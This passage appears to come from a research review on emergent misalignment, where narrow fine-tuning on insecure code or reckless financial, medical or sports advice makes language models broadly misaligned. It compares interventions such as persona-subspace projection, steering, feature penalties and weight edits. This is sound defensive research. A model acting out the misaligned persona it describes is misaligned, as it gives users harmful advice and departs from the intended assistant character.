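Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept-ablation fine-tuning in 2025. They find candidate directions with sparse autoencoders or principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation. They project the chosen directions out of the activations throughout training, then test the finished model without the projection. According to Drake and Eberstadt, this reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. One drawback is that someone has to train a misaligned model first, because the directions come from comparing the original model with a fine-tuned one.

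Drake and Eberstadt used a single persona direction instead. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA and projected the direction out of a band of late layers. The misalignment rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% after ordinary training and 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. With 800 answers per model, 1.6% and 4.4% are about 13 and 35 misaligned answers, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference. But each rate comes from one training run, and one of their ordinary LoRA runs on the same data also produced almost no misalignment.

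They report that the model kept most of its narrow skill, since it wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control. But they also report 27.8% for ordinary training. If all three figures use the same measure, projecting out any direction, even a random one, removed much of the skill.

Nadaf obtained a much larger effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using the persona subspaces he extracted from the original model. He trained the model on risky financial advice while projecting up to four dimensions out of the activations at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. The projection also acts on the gradient passing back through these layers, so earlier layers receive no signal to move the activations along the subspace. Across three training runs, none of the 2,100 answers was misaligned, compared with 27.7% after ordinary training and 27.5% when he projected out a random subspace.

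The result held under several changes. After a second epoch, the rate was 0.02%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary training. When the training data was extreme-sports advice, the rate was 0.0%, compared with 25.9%. The rate also stayed at 0.0% when Nadaf first removed the part of the subspace that overlaps with the direction for the assistant's character, so damage to that direction does not explain the effect.

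The random control is weaker than it looks because a random four-dimensional subspace contains on average only 0.08% of an activation's squared length, and the persona subspace contains much more. Projecting out any directions that the model uses heavily might have a large effect, whatever they represent. Nadaf did not run a control with other directions that the model uses as heavily as the persona directions.

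### Whether bad advice is part of the persona

Nadaf's projection removed the narrow change along with the broad one. He measured narrow adherence, the share of answers on the training subject that still show the trained behaviour, and had decided in advance that it should fall by no more than five percentage points. It fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The finished model gave good advice on both general and financial questions.

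A likely reason is that the subspace separates a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and the training data consist of a reckless speaker's financial advice. If the model represents recklessness about money through a general representation of recklessness, it cannot lose the general representation and still learn to be reckless about money.

The measurements cannot confirm this, because both rates come from the same judge's alignment score. An answer to a financial question counts as narrow adherence if it scores below 50, and an answer to a general question counts as misaligned if it scores below the usual cut-off of 30. Anything that raises alignment scores everywhere will reduce both rates. The model did stop giving bad financial advice, but we cannot tell from its scores whether the projection removed recklessness in particular or the ability to adopt any bad character. Nadaf could have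 tested this by asking the model to write as a bad character, but did not do so for this model.

Another possible reason is that Nadaf trained the model to give bad advice with the persona subspace removed, then restored the subspace for the test. The original model's activations have a measurable component in this subspace, and restoring it might override the effect of the training. If so, the model would still give bad financial advice when the subspace was removed again, which would be easy to check.

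Insecure code may be easier to separate from a persona than reckless advice, since a programmer can write a security hole through ignorance. This would fit the finding that Drake and Eberstadt's model partly kept the coding skill. The two experiments also differ in model size, layers and the number of directions removed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Why the same projection on the weight gradient did nothing

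Nadaf also tried to prevent the weights from learning to write along the persona subspace. For this experiment he placed LoRA adapters only on the two kinds of matrix that write directly to the residual stream, the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks. At every step, he changed the gradient of each adapter's B matrix to

∇B ← (I − UUᵀ)∇B

where the columns of U span the persona subspaces of the three layers, at most 12 dimensions in total. This should stop the adapter from writing along the persona directly. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% for the same adapters without the filter. Narrow adherence was also unaffected, at 0.819 against 0.801.

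The filter probably fails because an adapter can move the activations along the persona direction p without writing p directly. Suppose a frozen layer adds 3 units of p for every unit of another direction q that it reads. If an adapter in an earlier layer writes one unit of q, the frozen layer will add 3 units of p. The filter does not affect this, because the adapter never wrote p. Projecting p out of the activations, by contrast, removes it regardless of which weights added it.

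Measurements of ordinary fine-tunes support this explanation. In Turner and colleagues' misaligned models, the persona component makes up only 0.3% of the squared size of the weight update, although the activations shift noticeably along the persona. Preventing a model from learning that component may therefore not change much.

When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, 11.5% of answers were misaligned and narrow adherence was 0.507. The model can therefore learn some of both behaviours by writing along at most 12 of the residual stream's 5120 dimensions, but ordinary training does not require this.

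He then tried a better-chosen set of weight directions, the eight he had built from the updates of misaligned models. Preventing a fine-tune from changing the weights along these directions lowered the margin in favour of misaligned text by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions. The rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also became much worse at depicting a bad character on request, with the corresponding margin falling from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random constraint left it almost unchanged. These directions therefore seem to be involved in portraying bad characters in general, including when a user asks for one.

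### Why steering away from the persona made misalignment worse

Drake and Eberstadt also pushed a model away from the persona during training. They subtracted a multiple of the persona direction from the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. This raised the average misalignment rate from 24.2% to 49.7%, with an increase of 23 to 27 points in each of three training runs. Subtracting a random direction of the same length gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%, so the increase is specific to the persona direction.

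Their explanation is that the weights compensate for the steering. Suppose the weights move the activations along the persona direction by w, and the researchers add s, for a total of w + s. If a total of 3 fits the training data best, training pushes w towards 3 − s, and only w remains when the steering stops.

| Intervention during training (invented numbers) | Movement during training | Movement after the intervention stops |
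|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Subtract 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Add 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Projection | 0 | No pressure to learn any |

Adding the direction is what *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls preventative steering. As Drake and Eberstadt describe it, supplying the trait from outside the weights cancels the pressure on them to acquire it. Subtracting the direction adds to that pressure.

The effect of steering strength fits this account. In one of the three runs, misalignment rates were 24.0%, 37.8% and 51.2% at steering strengths of 0, 2 and 4. The two increases are almost equal, which is roughly what we would expect if the weights compensated in full each time. A more direct test would measure whether the finished model's activations have moved further along the persona direction by the amount subtracted.

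Drake and Eberstadt argue from the reversal that removing the direction works for training data whose harm is hidden, such as insecure code, but can backfire for openly harmful data, such as bad medical advice. But they also changed the method, using projection for the code and subtraction for the medical advice. Nadaf used projection and eliminated the misalignment caused by training on harmful financial and sports advice, which is also openly harmful data. He used LoRA on a larger model, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the reversal comes from subtracting the direction rather than from the kind of data.

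Projection avoids the problem because it keeps the component along the direction at zero for any values of the weights. The gradient therefore does not push the weights to restore that component. Training can still produce the same behaviour through other directions.

### Blocking selected features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu provide the best evidence that training can keep bad advice narrow by restricting a few internal features. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on sets of incorrect advice. To choose the features, they first misaligned a copy of the model with financial advice and used a sparse autoencoder to compare it with the original at layer 20 of 32. Among the features whose activity had changed most, they looked for ones that could both misalign the original model and repair the misaligned copy when used for steering. They kept 20 of these and trained a new copy with the loss

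L = L_train + λΣₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

where zₖ is the activity of feature k in the model being trained and zₖ⁰ is its activity in the original model on the same text. For features whose activity falls as a model becomes misaligned, the two terms change places. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction, so the model remains free to change in every other way.

After one epoch of training on financial advice, a strong penalty reduced misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing layers 21 to 32 reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence. The researchers then used the same 20 features to restrict training on six sets of harmful examples. At one penalty strength, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the rate of bad answers on the training subject fell by only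 4% of its original value. They also found large reductions in two other models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The choice of features matters, because penalising random features, or those that had changed most, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all. Penalising the same selected features also worked across training sets, which is further evidence that advice on different subjects misaligns a model partly through shared structure.

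These results count against the idea that a model must lose its narrow bad behaviour along with its broad misalignment. Nadaf's model may have lost both because his subspace represents recklessness. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, by contrast, count incorrect advice as success on the training subject, and incorrect advice need not be reckless. Their penalty also lets each feature stay at its original level, while a projection removes the component altogether. The 4% figure is imprecise because each training subject has only 30 to 100 test prompts, but a complete loss like the one in Nadaf's model would have been obvious.

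When the researchers continued training for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. It also returned when they froze every layer after 20, so changes in those layers are not necessary for its return. They tested this because the penalty's gradient reaches only the layers up to 20, so later layers might have been compensating for the restriction.

Activation patching supported the same conclusion. In the model whose misalignment had returned, the researchers replaced the layer-20 activations with the original model's at each token of the answer. This eliminated the misalignment without making the answers less coherent. The layers after 20 still had their fine-tuned weights, so the misalignment must depend on something already present in the layer-20 activations. When the researchers repeated their feature search on this model, they found new features at layer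 20 that could also steer it. The earlier layers had apparently learned to produce misalignment through features that were not among the original 20.

Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower over several epochs. This suggests that 20 features cover only part of the relevant activity. Nadaf reports that *Persona Vectors* found a similar problem with penalising movement along a trait direction, because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

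### General penalties and their costs

A provider that lets customers fine-tune its models cannot always find the relevant features for each training set. Kaczér and colleagues therefore tested methods that need no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. They trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on four harmful datasets (code, law, medicine and security). They also trained on harmless tasks to check whether the methods interfered with ordinary learning.

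One method applied a KL penalty like that of Soligo and colleagues, but on the training data instead of text on other subjects. It substantially reduced emergent misalignment and kept answers coherent. However, it made some harmless tasks harder to learn, especially arithmetic with redefined symbols, such as swapping plus and times so that 4 + 2 equals 8.

The penalty is larger when the new answer was less likely in the original model. Suppose fine-tuning should raise the probability of the correct answer to 0.9, and treat all other answers as one alternative. If the original probability was 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the original probability was 0.001, the divergence is about 5.9, 16 times as much. The penalty therefore resists any large change in behaviour, whether harmful or useful.

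Kaczér and colleagues also tested LDIFS, an older method against forgetting, which penalises the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations at every fifth layer. It allowed the model to learn well but did not prevent emergent misalignment. The geometry may explain this, because the penalty adds up squared movement in every direction. In Drake and Eberstadt's misaligned LoRA model, movement along the persona direction accounted for only about 1% of that sum, so training can lower the penalty a great deal by reducing the other 99%.

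Mixing in harmless examples from a general instruction dataset worked better than LDIFS and did not interfere with the arithmetic task. But as the share of these examples increased, the model gave incoherent answers more often. This method changes the training data, as does inoculation, which rewords the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks requested.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared feature blocking with a KL penalty, preventative steering, inoculation and steering after training. Averaged over six training sets, blocking reduced misalignment more than any of the other methods for a similar loss of behaviour on the training subject. They developed the blocking method themselves, so an independent comparison would be valuable. Still, the result suggests that restricting the relevant features sacrifices less of the behaviour on the training subject than restricting all changes in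 behaviour.

### Removal after training

Projection works less well on a model that is already misaligned. Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of a misaligned model from Turner and colleagues while the model generated answers, and the misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. Nadaf estimates that this removes 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Projecting out a random subspace made no difference.

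Drake and Eberstadt removed more of the misalignment in a model they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Projecting the model's own persona direction out of a band of layers reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while the random control stayed near 22%. Projecting it out of every layer reduced misalignment to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

The remaining misalignment could come from other directions, or later layers could restore the removed direction after the projection. Misalignment fell further when Drake and Eberstadt used every layer, which is consistent with the second explanation, but the model also lost coherence, so general damage might have contributed. Nadaf projected at only three layers, so his 36% may underestimate how much of the misalignment depends on the subspace.

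Nadaf's attempts to edit the finished weights failed. In one, he subtracted the persona component (the 0.3% mentioned earlier) from the weight updates of three misaligned models, which had no more effect than subtracting a random component of the same size. In another, he tried to remove a general tendency to misbehave while keeping the ability to portray a bad author. The edit reduced the ability at least as much as the tendency, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out some separation between the two.

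The remaining edit removed the persona subspace from the columns of the matrices that write to the residual stream. To test whether the subspace was gone, Nadaf added the persona direction to the edited model's activations in increasing doses. The model began to favour misaligned text at the same dose as an unedited model. When he extracted the persona subspace again, about 97% of it lay within the subspace he had tried to clear.

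All three edits used the persona directions found in the activations, which are a poor guide to the weights that produce misalignment. Nadaf did not try removing the eight weight directions built from misaligned models after training, so his results do not show that every weight edit would fail. He also judged the edits by changes in log-probability rather than by sampling answers.

Kaczér and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, an existing method that also edits weights after training, and the edited models were still broadly misaligned. SafeLoRA compares each adapter matrix with the weight change that turned the base model into an aligned assistant, and projects the matrix onto that change if the two are too dissimilar. These directions differ from the ones Nadaf used, so his failures are less likely to be due only to an unlucky choice of direction.

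### One easy route among several

The projections during training are good evidence that movement along persona directions helps cause broad misalignment under ordinary fine-tuning. Random projections left the rate of misalignment almost unchanged, so general disturbance to training is not enough to explain the effect. Steering away from the persona supports the same conclusion, because the weights had to learn more movement along these directions, and misalignment also increased.

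The return of misalignment in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's models limits this conclusion. The models became broadly misaligned as training continued, even though they could not use those 20 features, which suggests that the features are not the only reason that bad advice spreads. This fits the view that the broad change is easier to learn. On that view, the persona directions may be the quickest way to learn it, but something about the data or the model still favours a broad solution when those directions are unavailable.

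Alternatively, the first 20 features might have covered only part of a persona, and the new features might belong to the same one. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by searching for features again each time misalignment returns and blocking all those found so far. If one persona is responsible, misalignment should stop returning after a few rounds, while the model still gives bad advice on the training subject. If misalignment keeps returning through unrelated features, blocking a fixed set of directions will not keep the change narrow, whichever directions are chosen.
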